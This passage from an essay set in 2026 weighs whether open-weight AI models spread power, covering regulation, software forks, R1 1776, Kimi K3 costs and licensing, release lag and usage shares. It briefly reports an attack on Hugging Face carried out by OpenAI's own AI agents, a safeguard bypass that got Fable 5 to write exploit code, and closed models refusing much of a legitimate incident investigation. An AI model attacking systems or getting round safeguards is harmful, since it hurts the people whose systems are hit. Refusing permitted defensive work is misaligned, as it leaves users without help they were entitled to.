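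Biology is also a problem for Hibbard's answer. A government may notice a secret project that fills a data centre, but a person who asks a downloaded model for advice needs only one copy, perhaps on a pair of desktop computers. A government would have to monitor a great many ordinary machines to find that person through their computer use, and such monitoring is itself a form of central control.

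Amodei presents the imbalance in biology as a hypothesis to test. Alexander is less alarmed, partly because the median attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by people outside governments killed nobody. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would give governments time to react. He admits that AI might improve so quickly that no small attack comes first as a warning.

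### Whether a disaster would bring a ban

Alexander predicts that governments would panic after that warning. If criminals use an open model to do billions of dollars of damage, or to kill two people with anthrax instead of one, he expects governments to ban open weights. He thinks the public resists even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster and then demands drastic action once one has begun, as with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Covid. He doesn't want a ban now. He says that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and that their supporters deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

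If he is right, publication could spread power for a few years and then lead to more concentrated control than before. A ban would leave the most capable models with the companies that never published theirs, and law-abiding users would probably give up their copies before criminals did.

The American debate of 2026 tests this only partly, because officials were mostly worried about China. In mid-July the White House was not ruling out executive action on open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Officials were looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, such as limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had examined putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would require Americans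 to get a licence to use their technology. It had not done so by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

In November, the administration was considering an even milder rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A US government website had been using one of Alibaba's models.

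Several politicians wanted more open models, as long as they were American. Republican congressman Gabe Evans sponsored the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists as introduced on 27 August. It passed a House subcommittee five days later. A press release from Evans's office, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), says the bill would have the Commerce Department remove barriers to American open models and publish assessments of the risks of leading foreign ones, including their help with biological or nuclear weapons. The release describes assessments and comparisons but no ban. In November a report by two House committees warned about dependence on Chinese models, and Uren says one of its key recommendations was to develop American alternatives.

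The government did tighten its control of hardware. In mid-November it issued rules that require overseas data centres serving companies in China and some other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). These rules could limit who trains new models, but they don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

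The reaction to the attack on Hugging Face fits Alexander's theory better. By 23 July, House members had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a law that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But the attack came from OpenAI's own agents, so it shows that a failure at a closed laboratory can also provoke demands for central control. A kill switch would also be far more effective against such a laboratory, because the government can order a company to turn off its servers but can't turn off every downloaded copy of a published model.

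For open weights, the government therefore has to act before publication. By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for a new regulator that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). One, the MONITOR Act, would require a licence to release an advanced model. None had become law. Democrats will control Congress from 2027, but Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

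So far the evidence supports Alexander's claim that harm leads quickly to proposals for central control, but not his claim that it leads to a ban. No major disaster involving an open model has tested the second claim, and his theory leaves out competition with China, which gave politicians a reason to promote open models. A licensing law might still restrict open weights without mentioning them. Officials can correct a mistaken approval later if the model is closed but not if it is open, so a cautious regulator would have good reason to refuse open models more often. A few officials would then decide which AI systems the public could own.

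The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes an incentive for open release. Leading laboratories want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. Under the proposal, they would get it only if they released capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The evaluators could block a dangerous release, but a laboratory that chose to keep all its models closed would lose the protection.

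## Whether a copy can become a working alternative

Rules that keep open models legal spread power only if people can do something useful with a copy. Supporters of openness often make the stronger claim that the right to fork a system limits its owner's power even over people who never leave the original. This claim comes from software, where programmers have tested it several times, but it is harder to apply to AI models.

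### How a threat to leave limits an owner

Suppose a company maintains a program that 10,000 firms use, and an independent version would cost $2 million a year to maintain. If every firm moved to the fork and paid an equal share, each would pay $200 a year. Moving also has its own costs, such as testing and retraining staff, which might come to $50 a year for each firm. A firm gains by leaving only if the company's new terms cost it more than

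*F*/*n* + *s*

where *F* is the yearly cost of maintaining the fork, *n* is the number of firms that move, and *s* is each firm's own cost of moving. Here the limit is $250. The company can raise its price by $240 and keep everyone, but if it raises the price by $300, it may lose them all. A sensible company stops below the limit, so the firms benefit from the right to fork even though nobody has used it.

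The threat depends on several conditions. The licence must allow an independent version. Otherwise, the firms must write a replacement from scratch, which makes *F* far larger. People who can work on the program must be available, and someone must pay them. Other users must also be willing to follow. If only 100 firms would move, the limit rises to $20,050 a year, and the threat does little to restrain the company.

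Money is often the hardest condition to meet, because a fork is usually free to use and each firm would rather let the others pay for it. A few large users can solve this, since a firm that would lose $5 million a year under the new terms comes out ahead even if it pays the fork's whole $2 million cost itself.

### Three software forks

LibreOffice is a fork of OpenOffice.org, a free set of office programs. The software company Oracle acquired OpenOffice.org in 2010 when it bought Sun Microsystems. Many outside contributors already disliked how much control Sun had kept, and they trusted Oracle less. That September, a group of them set up a foundation and released their own version. They had an open licence, experienced programmers and support from companies that sold Linux, but Oracle owned the name. The organisations that package Linux for the public soon replaced OpenOffice.org with LibreOffice,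 and most of their users switched without having to make a choice. Oracle gave up its commercial version in April 2011 and later donated the code to the Apache Software Foundation.

Valkey is a fork of Redis, a database that many websites use to fetch information quickly. In March 2024 the company behind Redis put future versions under licences that stopped cloud companies from freely selling Redis as a service. Eight days later, the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, with Amazon, Google and Oracle among its backers. Valkey started from the last version of Redis under the old licence, which the company couldn't withdraw, and some of Valkey's programmers had worked on Redis for years. In May 2025 the company again offered Redis under an open source licence.

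In August 2023, HashiCorp restricted the use of Terraform, its tool for setting up servers and cloud services, in competing products. Several of the affected competitors published a manifesto that asked HashiCorp to reverse the change and threatened to fork Terraform if it didn't. They released a stable version of their fork, OpenTofu, within five months, but HashiCorp kept the new licence, and IBM later bought the company for $6.4 billion.

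All three groups of developers produced a working alternative, so a fork can protect the people who move to it. The evidence that forks restrain owners is more mixed, because Redis partly gave way, while HashiCorp didn't give way at all. These cases probably understate the power of the threat, though, since they include only owners it failed to deter, and an owner who drops a plan for fear of a fork leaves no fork to study.

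### Who the right to fork has freed

The free software movement wanted to give freedom to computer users. In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, Kelkar (2026) argues that the open source movement that grew out of it failed to do this and freed developers instead.

Part of Kelkar's explanation is that users and developers were once often the same people. The early buyers of computers were mostly laboratories and other organisations that wrote their own programs, and manufacturers commonly sent them source code to modify. AT&T licensed its Unix operating system for between $150 and $800 to universities, whose programmers adapted it for their own work. Kelkar thinks the world changed around the movement, not that anybody betrayed it.

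Kelkar is replying to Ben Recht, a colleague who wants researchers to build an alternative to the large AI laboratories, starting with open weights. Kelkar warns that people who agree on open weights may want them for different purposes, and that the movement has to decide whom it wants to free.

Valkey fits Kelkar's argument well. Amazon and Google avoided Redis's new terms, but someone shopping on a website that uses Valkey probably doesn't know it exists and can't switch the site to another database. LibreOffice fits less well, because anyone can install it on their own computer and use it for free. Users can also gain indirectly when developers have more choice, since a website with lower costs may charge less. The argument is strongest for programs that run on someone else's machines, which is how most people use large AI models.

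### Changing a model without explaining it

To fork a model, developers first download the weights and host them, which means loading them onto suitable machines and answering requests. They can then fine-tune the model if they dislike how it behaves. They also have to maintain it as hardware changes, users find faults and competitors improve.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, took the first three steps in February 2025 with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 was good at reasoning but evaded questions on subjects politically sensitive in China. *R1 1776* describes a version that Perplexity trained further to remove this censorship. Perplexity published the altered weights of the 671-billion-parameter model.

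According to eWeek, human experts identified about 300 topics that R1 might censor, and Perplexity collected prompts likely to produce censored answers. It then used Nvidia's NeMo software to train the model to answer more openly. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 repeated China's claim to Taiwan and gave no financial forecast. The altered model gave a financial analysis and discussed possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

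Developers changed R1's answers without having to find out how the model produced them. If the model is likely to begin an answer with a political slogan, a developer can supply a better answer and train the model on it using the original procedure. After thousands of examples, the evasions become rarer, but the developer doesn't learn which of the model's 671 billion parameters caused them.

Perplexity tested the result on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human reviewers and other language models judged how often it evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. The company reports that the model stayed fully "uncensored" and did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning. But Perplexity chose the sensitive topics, wrote the tests and had a product to promote. The tests could also easily miss sensitive topics that its experts hadn't thought of.

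In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues (2025) independently tested a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters, using an automated method to search for subjects the model refuses to discuss. The model performed well at full precision, but a compressed copy produced refusals that matched the Chinese government's positions.

Compression stores each weight with fewer digits so the model fits on cheaper hardware. This could undo fine-tuning. For example, if Perplexity's training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1, the weight goes back to 0.5. Fine-tuning often makes many small changes like this. Rager and colleagues' result doesn't prove that this happened, but it suggests that the extra training had covered up some of the old behaviour rather than removed it. People who can't afford to run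 the full model are the most likely to use a compressed copy, so they may get a different model from the one its makers tested.

Even so, R1 1776 is good evidence that outsiders can override a developer's choices. DeepSeek couldn't stop Perplexity from changing its model, and anyone could download Perplexity's version and change it again. Perplexity's page lists 11 fine-tuned models that others made from it.

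### Why Perplexity couldn't make the next R1

A fork of a program can be developed independently of the original. Valkey's developers had the source code, which is what programmers edit, and released a new major version within six months. Perplexity had only DeepSeek's trained model, R1. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index that January, found that DeepSeek had withheld crucial parts of its training process and the data for both pre-training and instruction tuning. Perplexity could adjust R1, but it couldn't build a successor from what DeepSeek had released.

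When the maker of a program fixes a fault, a fork's developers can often copy the few lines that changed. A new version of a model, however, may differ in nearly all of its weights, with no particular group responsible for the improvement. To benefit from the improved R1 that DeepSeek published in May 2025, Perplexity would have had to download the new weights and repeat its own training and tests. People sometimes combine related models by adding or averaging their weights, but they have to test the result to find out how it behaves.

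The owner of a fork like R1 1776 has a permanent copy of one generation of the model but depends on someone else for the next. If DeepSeek had stopped publishing, R1 1776 would have kept working while newer models overtook it. A company with enough data, researchers and computing power could train its own successor, but it would have had little need for DeepSeek's weights.

Outsiders are much better at maintaining the software around a model. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team that makes vLLM, a free program for running language models, describes an example. Moonshot AI published fast code for part of Kimi K3's calculations. An independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, improved it for an older type of Nvidia processor, and within a day the vLLM team had tested his changes on newer machines and added them to its own program. Hibbard hoped for this kind of cooperation, but Mishra was working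 on readable code and didn't have to understand or change what Kimi K3 had learned.

### The hardware for Kimi K3

People who download Kimi K3 need a lot of hardware to run it. At 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Many data-centre accelerators have 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters alone would take 18 of them. At 16 bits each, a common precision for language models, the parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes and need 70 accelerators.

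Moonshot AI released the 4-bit version of its model. *Kimi K3* reports that the company used 4-bit weights during training from the instruction-tuning stage onward, so the released version isn't a rough copy of a better 16-bit model that the company kept back.

The real files are a little larger than the simple calculation suggests. In *27th July 2026*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, which would fill 20 accelerators. Part of the difference comes from the number format, in which each group of 32 weights shares an extra 8-bit number that sets their scale. That raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored more precisely.

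Twenty accelerators would still leave hardly any memory for the user's text and the model's calculations. The *Kimi K3* guide for SGLang, another free program for running models, recommends 32 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100s, 16 of the larger H200s or eight of the newer B300s. The cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s, at $64 an hour. According to the guide, nobody has remeasured the model's accuracy on any of the setups it recommends, so a careful user has to test their own copy.

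| Kimi K3 | Memory | Accelerators with 80 GB each |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at exactly 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 18 |
| Weights as Moonshot released them | 1.56 TB | 20 |
| Hyperstack's working setup | 1.56 TB, plus working space | 32 |
| Weights at 16 bits (hypothetical) | 5.6 TB | 70 |
| Full fine-tuning with a common method | about 45 TB | 560 |

The last row assumes 16 bytes per parameter, because during training the computer also has to store a proposed change for each weight and a record of earlier changes. Some methods instead keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones, which takes only somewhat more memory than running the model. Most people who adapt Kimi K3 will probably have to use such a method.

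At $64 an hour, Hyperstack's setup would cost about $561,000 a year. A hospital group or a university could pay that, but very few individuals could. It would also be poor value for one person. vLLM measured 118 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for a single user, or about 425,000 an hour, on more modern hardware and without its special method for speeding up answers. At the $15 per million tokens that most hosts were charging, according to Willison, the same output would cost about $6.40, a tenth of the machines' hourly cost. A private copy would therefore need about ten busy users to match the hosts' price, leaving aside the smaller charge for the text users send in.

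Most people who want to leave Moonshot's service will therefore go to another company that hosts the model. Switching is easy, since seven other companies were already offering the model on the day Moonshot released the weights. Smaller models give users more independence. Muse Spark Open, for example, can run on two desktop computers.

### What the licence lets Moonshot control

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 restricts those other hosts. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model, subject to two main conditions. A company that sells access to language models, and whose group has earned more than $20 million in total over any 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses Kimi K3 commercially. This rule also applies to fine-tuned versions. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display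 the name "Kimi K3".

Companies are exempt from both conditions if they use the model only internally, or if they use it through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners. A bank can therefore run Kimi K3 for its staff and adapt it however it likes without asking Moonshot.

A cloud company is in a much weaker position. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. A smaller host could operate without an agreement, but $20 million would cover a year's rent for only about 35 setups like Hyperstack's. Moonshot can therefore influence which companies offer its model on a large scale, and on what terms. Most of the seven early hosts charged the same price as Moonshot, which could reflect their agreements, similar costs or a lack of competition in the first days.

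The restriction is new. Kimi K2's licence required only displaying the name, and anyone can still use K2 on those terms. Valkey's backers relied on the same protection when they started from an old version of Redis. It helped them more because they could keep improving the database themselves, while a host that stays with K2 has a model that Moonshot has already surpassed.

### The suspension of Fable 5

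Two events in the summer of 2026 showed what can happen to people who depend on closed models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the American government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone.

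Companies that resold access to Claude Fable 5 could do nothing about its suspension. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it didn't know "if or when" the model would come back.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and says that less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

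After almost three weeks without the model, customers got it back with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic objected to the order and wanted to keep serving its customers, but those who lost access were left in the same position as if the company had abused its power as a supplier. Moving to another American company wouldn't have removed the risk, since the government could send that company a similar order. Someone with a strong open model on their own machines could have kept working.

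Customers who switched to an open model would have had to accept a weaker one, however. On 16 June, during the suspension, Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face would use a month later. In Moonshot's table of test results, Fable 5 scores 70 on the programming test DeepSWE and GLM-5.2 scores 46. Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that stayed available throughout, scores 59 on DeepSWE and about the same as GLM-5.2 on another test, FrontierSWE. Many customers could therefore switch to Opus 4.8 without leaving Anthropic. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it was suspended, so few customers can have built much that depended on it. The suspension is clear evidence that a closed model can disappear within hours, but much weaker evidence that customers needed an open one.

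### Hugging Face's investigation

The attack on Hugging Face came less than two weeks after Fable 5 returned. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the attackers' AI agents had done. The company wanted AI models to work out the order of events, find the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

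The investigators had to submit many real attack commands, which triggered the safeguards of the closed models they tried first. In a later report, Hugging Face identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. The attack data and credentials never left its systems. According to Hugging Face, a separate AI-assisted monitoring system had already detected the attack, and GLM-5.2 was used afterwards to investigate it. An earlier Fortune article (2026) reported that Hugging Face had also used the Chinese model to detect the attack.

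The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence for open weights than the suspension of Fable 5, because the closed models were available and still couldn't do the job. Hugging Face only had to download and host GLM-5.2, which was good enough without fine-tuning or help from Zhipu. According to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, GLM-5.2 uses the permissive MIT licence, so licensing wasn't an obstacle either.

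But few victims of a cyberattack are as well prepared as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and already had the machines and engineers it needed. It advises others to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. In June it made them stricter still to address the government's concerns. Nobody has shown that the June change caused any of the refusals Hugging Face met in July, and Opus refused too. But the timing suggests how pressure on a supplier can make its product less useful to customers who had no part in the dispute.

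Suppliers could reduce the problem by checking who their customers are. Anthropic already gave selected organisations access to Mythos 5 for defensive work, and a similar arrangement might have let Hugging Face's investigators use a closed model. But the investigators would have needed Anthropic's approval, and they would still have had to send the attackers' data and their own credentials to another company.

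## Whether open models have reduced concentration so far

Hugging Face's investigators could finish their work because Zhipu AI had published a good enough model a month earlier. If the best open model had been two years behind the closed ones, the right to run it privately would have helped them much less. Whether publication has spread power therefore depends on how far behind open models are, how much people use them and who makes them.

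### How far behind the open models are

The release lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates it as

lag = *D* − *T*

where *D* is the open model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high on the same index. By this method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

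Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The estimate is based on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 score 150 or less. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 lagged behind it by 153 days, or five months.

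This answer is imprecise because Epoch's margin of error puts Kimi K2.6's score anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score were 150, the first model to match it would be GPT-5, and the lag would be more than eight months. If it were 155, the first match would date from February 2026, and the lag would be about two and a half months. An average over several models is more reliable, but the difference between Epoch's estimate of four months and its earlier estimate of three may not mean much.

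Mozilla got a similar answer from different data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that each model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long skilled people take. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. In its fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. Mozilla puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which would put a leading open model of the same date at about seven hours.

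Mozilla draws too sharp a line when it says that either kind of model "does the job" on tasks under eight hours and that neither does on tasks over twelve. A model with a 12-hour result still fails half of its 12-hour tasks and succeeds at some longer ones. In Mozilla's fit, the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months. At that rate they would catch up completely in about 11 months, which seems optimistic, since Epoch's estimate of the lag went up. Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified.

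Open models lag further behind in some fields. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, the best open model for cyber work in October 2026, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture from photographs, open models were about seven months behind.

Open models haven't steadily caught up with closed ones either. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 arrived only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) gives figures from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models. The closed models' advantage shrank from 8% in January 2024 to 0.5% in August 2024, and R1 briefly eliminated it in February 2025.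 By March 2026 it had risen to 3.3%.

### Whether four months is a long time

Four months is a short wait for most customers. If a closed model first becomes good enough to process insurance claims in January and an open one matches it in May, an insurer that finds the closed model too expensive only has to wait until then. An AI company therefore has a few months before it must offer something better or charge less, whereas a drug company with a new patent can keep competitors away for many years.

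But a company that keeps improving its model is always four months ahead of the best open model. Some customers need the best model available because a mistake would cost them more than the model does. Even open models that follow closely behind don't help these customers much.

Four months could also be long enough for someone to use AI against other people. A group with the best model for finding software flaws could break into systems before defenders had an equally good open model, and by Epoch's cyber figures it would have six or seven months to do so, not four. If AI sped up research as much as Dwarkesh Patel suggests it might, a four-month lag would equal one to two years of research at today's pace.

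The release lag also leaves out the time before a closed model's release. Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders who use a model while it is still internal. With a four-month release lag, if a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, its staff are seven months ahead of people with open models. Outsiders can't calculate this longer lag because they don't know when the company finished the model. The four-month figure is fairly good evidence that customers can soon find a substitute for a closed model, but it provides little evidence about how long a company has capabilities that outsiders lack.

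### Shares of use and shares of money

A substitute limits a supplier's power more if customers are willing to use it. The most detailed monthly figures on this come from Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers the period up to June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) adds July. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports Vercel's figures for August, and Banyan Hill, an investment newsletter, reports September's.

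| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | Vercel |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | Vercel |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| August | 56% | 14% | TechCentral.ie |
| September | over 71% | about 23% | Banyan Hill |

Other reports agree on the trend but not on every number. heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) also puts the latest token share above 70%. For December 2025, Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026) gives 7%, while TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (2026) gives 10%. TechRadar and TechCentral.ie give 13% for April rather than 11%. Vercel revises its figures for earlier months, which may explain some of the differences.

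Vercel's customers aren't typical AI users. They can change models by editing one line of code, so they probably switch more readily than a bank with a two-year contract. Cadena 3's *Jev se convierte en el modelo de IA más adoptado de Vercel* (2026) cautions that the gateway may understate the use of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose customers can also buy from them directly. But Vercel's open-weight shares include only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (which it calls Z.ai), leaving out open models from companies such as Alibaba and Google. The gateway also doesn't record use of models that companies run on their own machines. Vercel calculates spending from list prices, ignoring discounts.

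Other evidence supports this. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz (2026) found that open-weight models processed 69.1% of the tokens he could assign to a named model on OpenRouter, a similar gateway. The American phone company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year, according to Infostart's account of a Financial Times article. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, so small price differences matter. Data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, show that frontier models' share of American firms' AI use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September (Fortune, 2026), though some of that use may have moved to cheap closed models.

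According to taz's *Report zu offenen KI-Modellen*, Mozilla's report found that open models account for only a fifth of use and 4% of revenue. The article doesn't say what sample or period these figures cover. In Mozilla's survey of developers adding AI to their applications, however, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

Estimates of how much people use open models include 79%, 71%, 23%, 20% and 4%, and they could all be true. The survey counts developers, so one who tries an open model once a month counts as much as AT&T. Vercel's figures cover one gateway in one month. The 20% figure may be older, since open models' share on Vercel's gateway was only 11% as recently as April.

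Open models have a larger share of tokens than of spending because they cost less per token. Suppose a company runs 71 million tokens through an open model at $1 per million and 29 million through a closed one at $8.20 per million. It pays $71 for the open model and about $238 for the closed one, so the open model accounts for 71% of the tokens but 23% of the spending.

Open models may have spread power even if they receive a low share of spending. If everyone ran a free model on their own computers, its developer would receive no share of revenue, and nobody would depend on that developer for access. Spending is better evidence of which tasks customers won't trust to a cheap model. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the gateway's coding tokens, but Anthropic collected more than 80% of the money.

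Revenue also pays for the compute to train the next model. Cadena 3 reports that spending on the frontier laboratories through Vercel's gateway grew tenfold even as their share fell. Open models have gained share in a fast-growing market without reducing their biggest competitors' revenue.

Many developers also find open models harder to deploy. @IT reports that 51% of the teams using open models in Mozilla's survey had released a finished product to real users, compared with 63% of those using closed models. Among large companies, the figures were 57% for open models and 73% for closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of tools and trust rather than the models' abilities, since a shortage of money should matter less in large companies.

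### Concentration by tokens and by spending

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

When market shares are in per cent, the index is 10,000 if one company has the whole market and 1,000 if ten companies have equal shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration.

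In July, Anthropic had 29.8% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek about 25%, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%. The squares of these shares add up to about 1,790. Vercel doesn't list every other developer's share, but together they could add at most about 240. For spending, the square of Anthropic's 65.1% share alone is 4,238.

| Herfindahl index for Vercel's gateway | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
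| By tokens | 2,220 to 2,280 | 1,790 to 2,030 |
| By spending | 4,140 to 4,320 | 4,430 to 4,860 |

In July, token use was as concentrated as if five or six companies had split it equally, but spending was as concentrated as if only slightly more than two had. Token use had become less concentrated, mainly because Google's share fell from 24% to 10.7%, while spending had become more concentrated, partly because Fable 5 returned from its suspension and took 13.2% of it.

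Spending has since become much less concentrated, if the later figures are comparable. Anthropic still had 64% of spending in August, according to TechCentral.ie. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that a later Vercel study put Anthropic at about 32% and OpenAI at nearly 15%. Unless another developer had overtaken Anthropic, the index could then have been at most about 2,700. Such a fast drop could reflect a real change in what customers buy, the departure of a few very large customers, or a change in how Vercel counts.

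The Herfindahl index treats all shares alike, but a 25% share gives DeepSeek less control than it would give Anthropic, because DeepSeek can't stop people from using weights they already have. Most of the customers in these figures weren't relying on that protection, however. Vercel counts companies that serve their own models, so these customers were buying from DeepSeek itself, though they could have moved elsewhere.

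### The position of Chinese developers

All four companies in Vercel's open-weight share are Chinese. The pattern is similar on OpenRouter, where eight of the ten most-used models by tokens had open weights in August 2026 and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. @IT reports that Chinese open models grew from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to more than 45% in April 2026.

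Download counts also favour Chinese developers. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads from Hugging Face by March 2026, compared with 476 million for Meta's Llama models. But downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same file every night, while a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Cumulative totals also include models that people no longer use.

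Hugging Face hosts many altered copies of models, including 11 that others made from R1 1776, so it can be hard to tell whose model somebody downloaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which describes its subject as power and participation, used human annotators as well as Hugging Face's download data. For studying power and participation, the number of downloads matters less than who made the original model and who adapted it.

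Chinese developers compete with one another, and no single company now dominates. Tunguz (2025) found that DeepSeek's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from nearly 80% in early 2025 to 40% by the end of the year. Shah (2025) reports that a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that no single open model had more than 25% of that use by late 2025. In June 2026, OpenRouter's five most-used models came from five different Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Tencent, MiniMax and Meituan).

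Competition among five Chinese companies protects customers against high prices, but all five answer to the same government. Chinese policy currently encourages open models, but if that policy changed, Beijing could tell all five to stop publishing. Among nine leading models on OpenRouter in mid-2026, Chinese ones processed about 18 trillion tokens a week and American ones about 5.5 trillion. That is a split of 77% to 23%, which gives a Herfindahl index by country of about 6,400. To someone worried about governments rather than companies, this looks like concentration that has moved to another country. Measured by spending, the same worry applies to the United States, since four American laboratories took 95% of the money on Vercel's gateway in June.

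The Chinese government has less power over models that people have already downloaded. According to @IT, at least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted services from Chinese developers, but companies have kept running the weights on their own systems while banning staff from using the services. If China ordered developers to stop publishing, those companies would keep their current models but get no successors. The American government can also cut people off, as it did with Fable 5. Customers who can choose between American closed models and Chinese open ones depend less on either government than customers with only one of these options, so the present arrangement spreads power somewhat. It would spread power more if several countries produced strong open models.

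### What would show that publication was the cause

Open models' rising share doesn't prove that publication reduced concentration. DeepSeek sells cheap access to its models through its own service, and it could have offered the same price without publishing any weights. Vercel thinks customers decide how good a model they need for a task, then choose by price, which also benefits cheap closed models. In July, GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family, accounted for 85% of the volume OpenAI added on Vercel's gateway.

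Cheaper hardware is probably not enough to explain the change. It reduces costs for both open and closed developers, so it would lower prices generally without giving customers much reason to switch. Vercel's average price per token fell by 13.6% in July because customers moved to cheaper models. The company calculates that the average would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. Cheaper hardware may still have helped new companies enter the market.

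New entrants are harder to rule out, because most of the successful ones publish their weights. A fair test would compare models of similar quality, price and age, some open and some closed. It would be even better to follow a model that starts out closed and becomes open:

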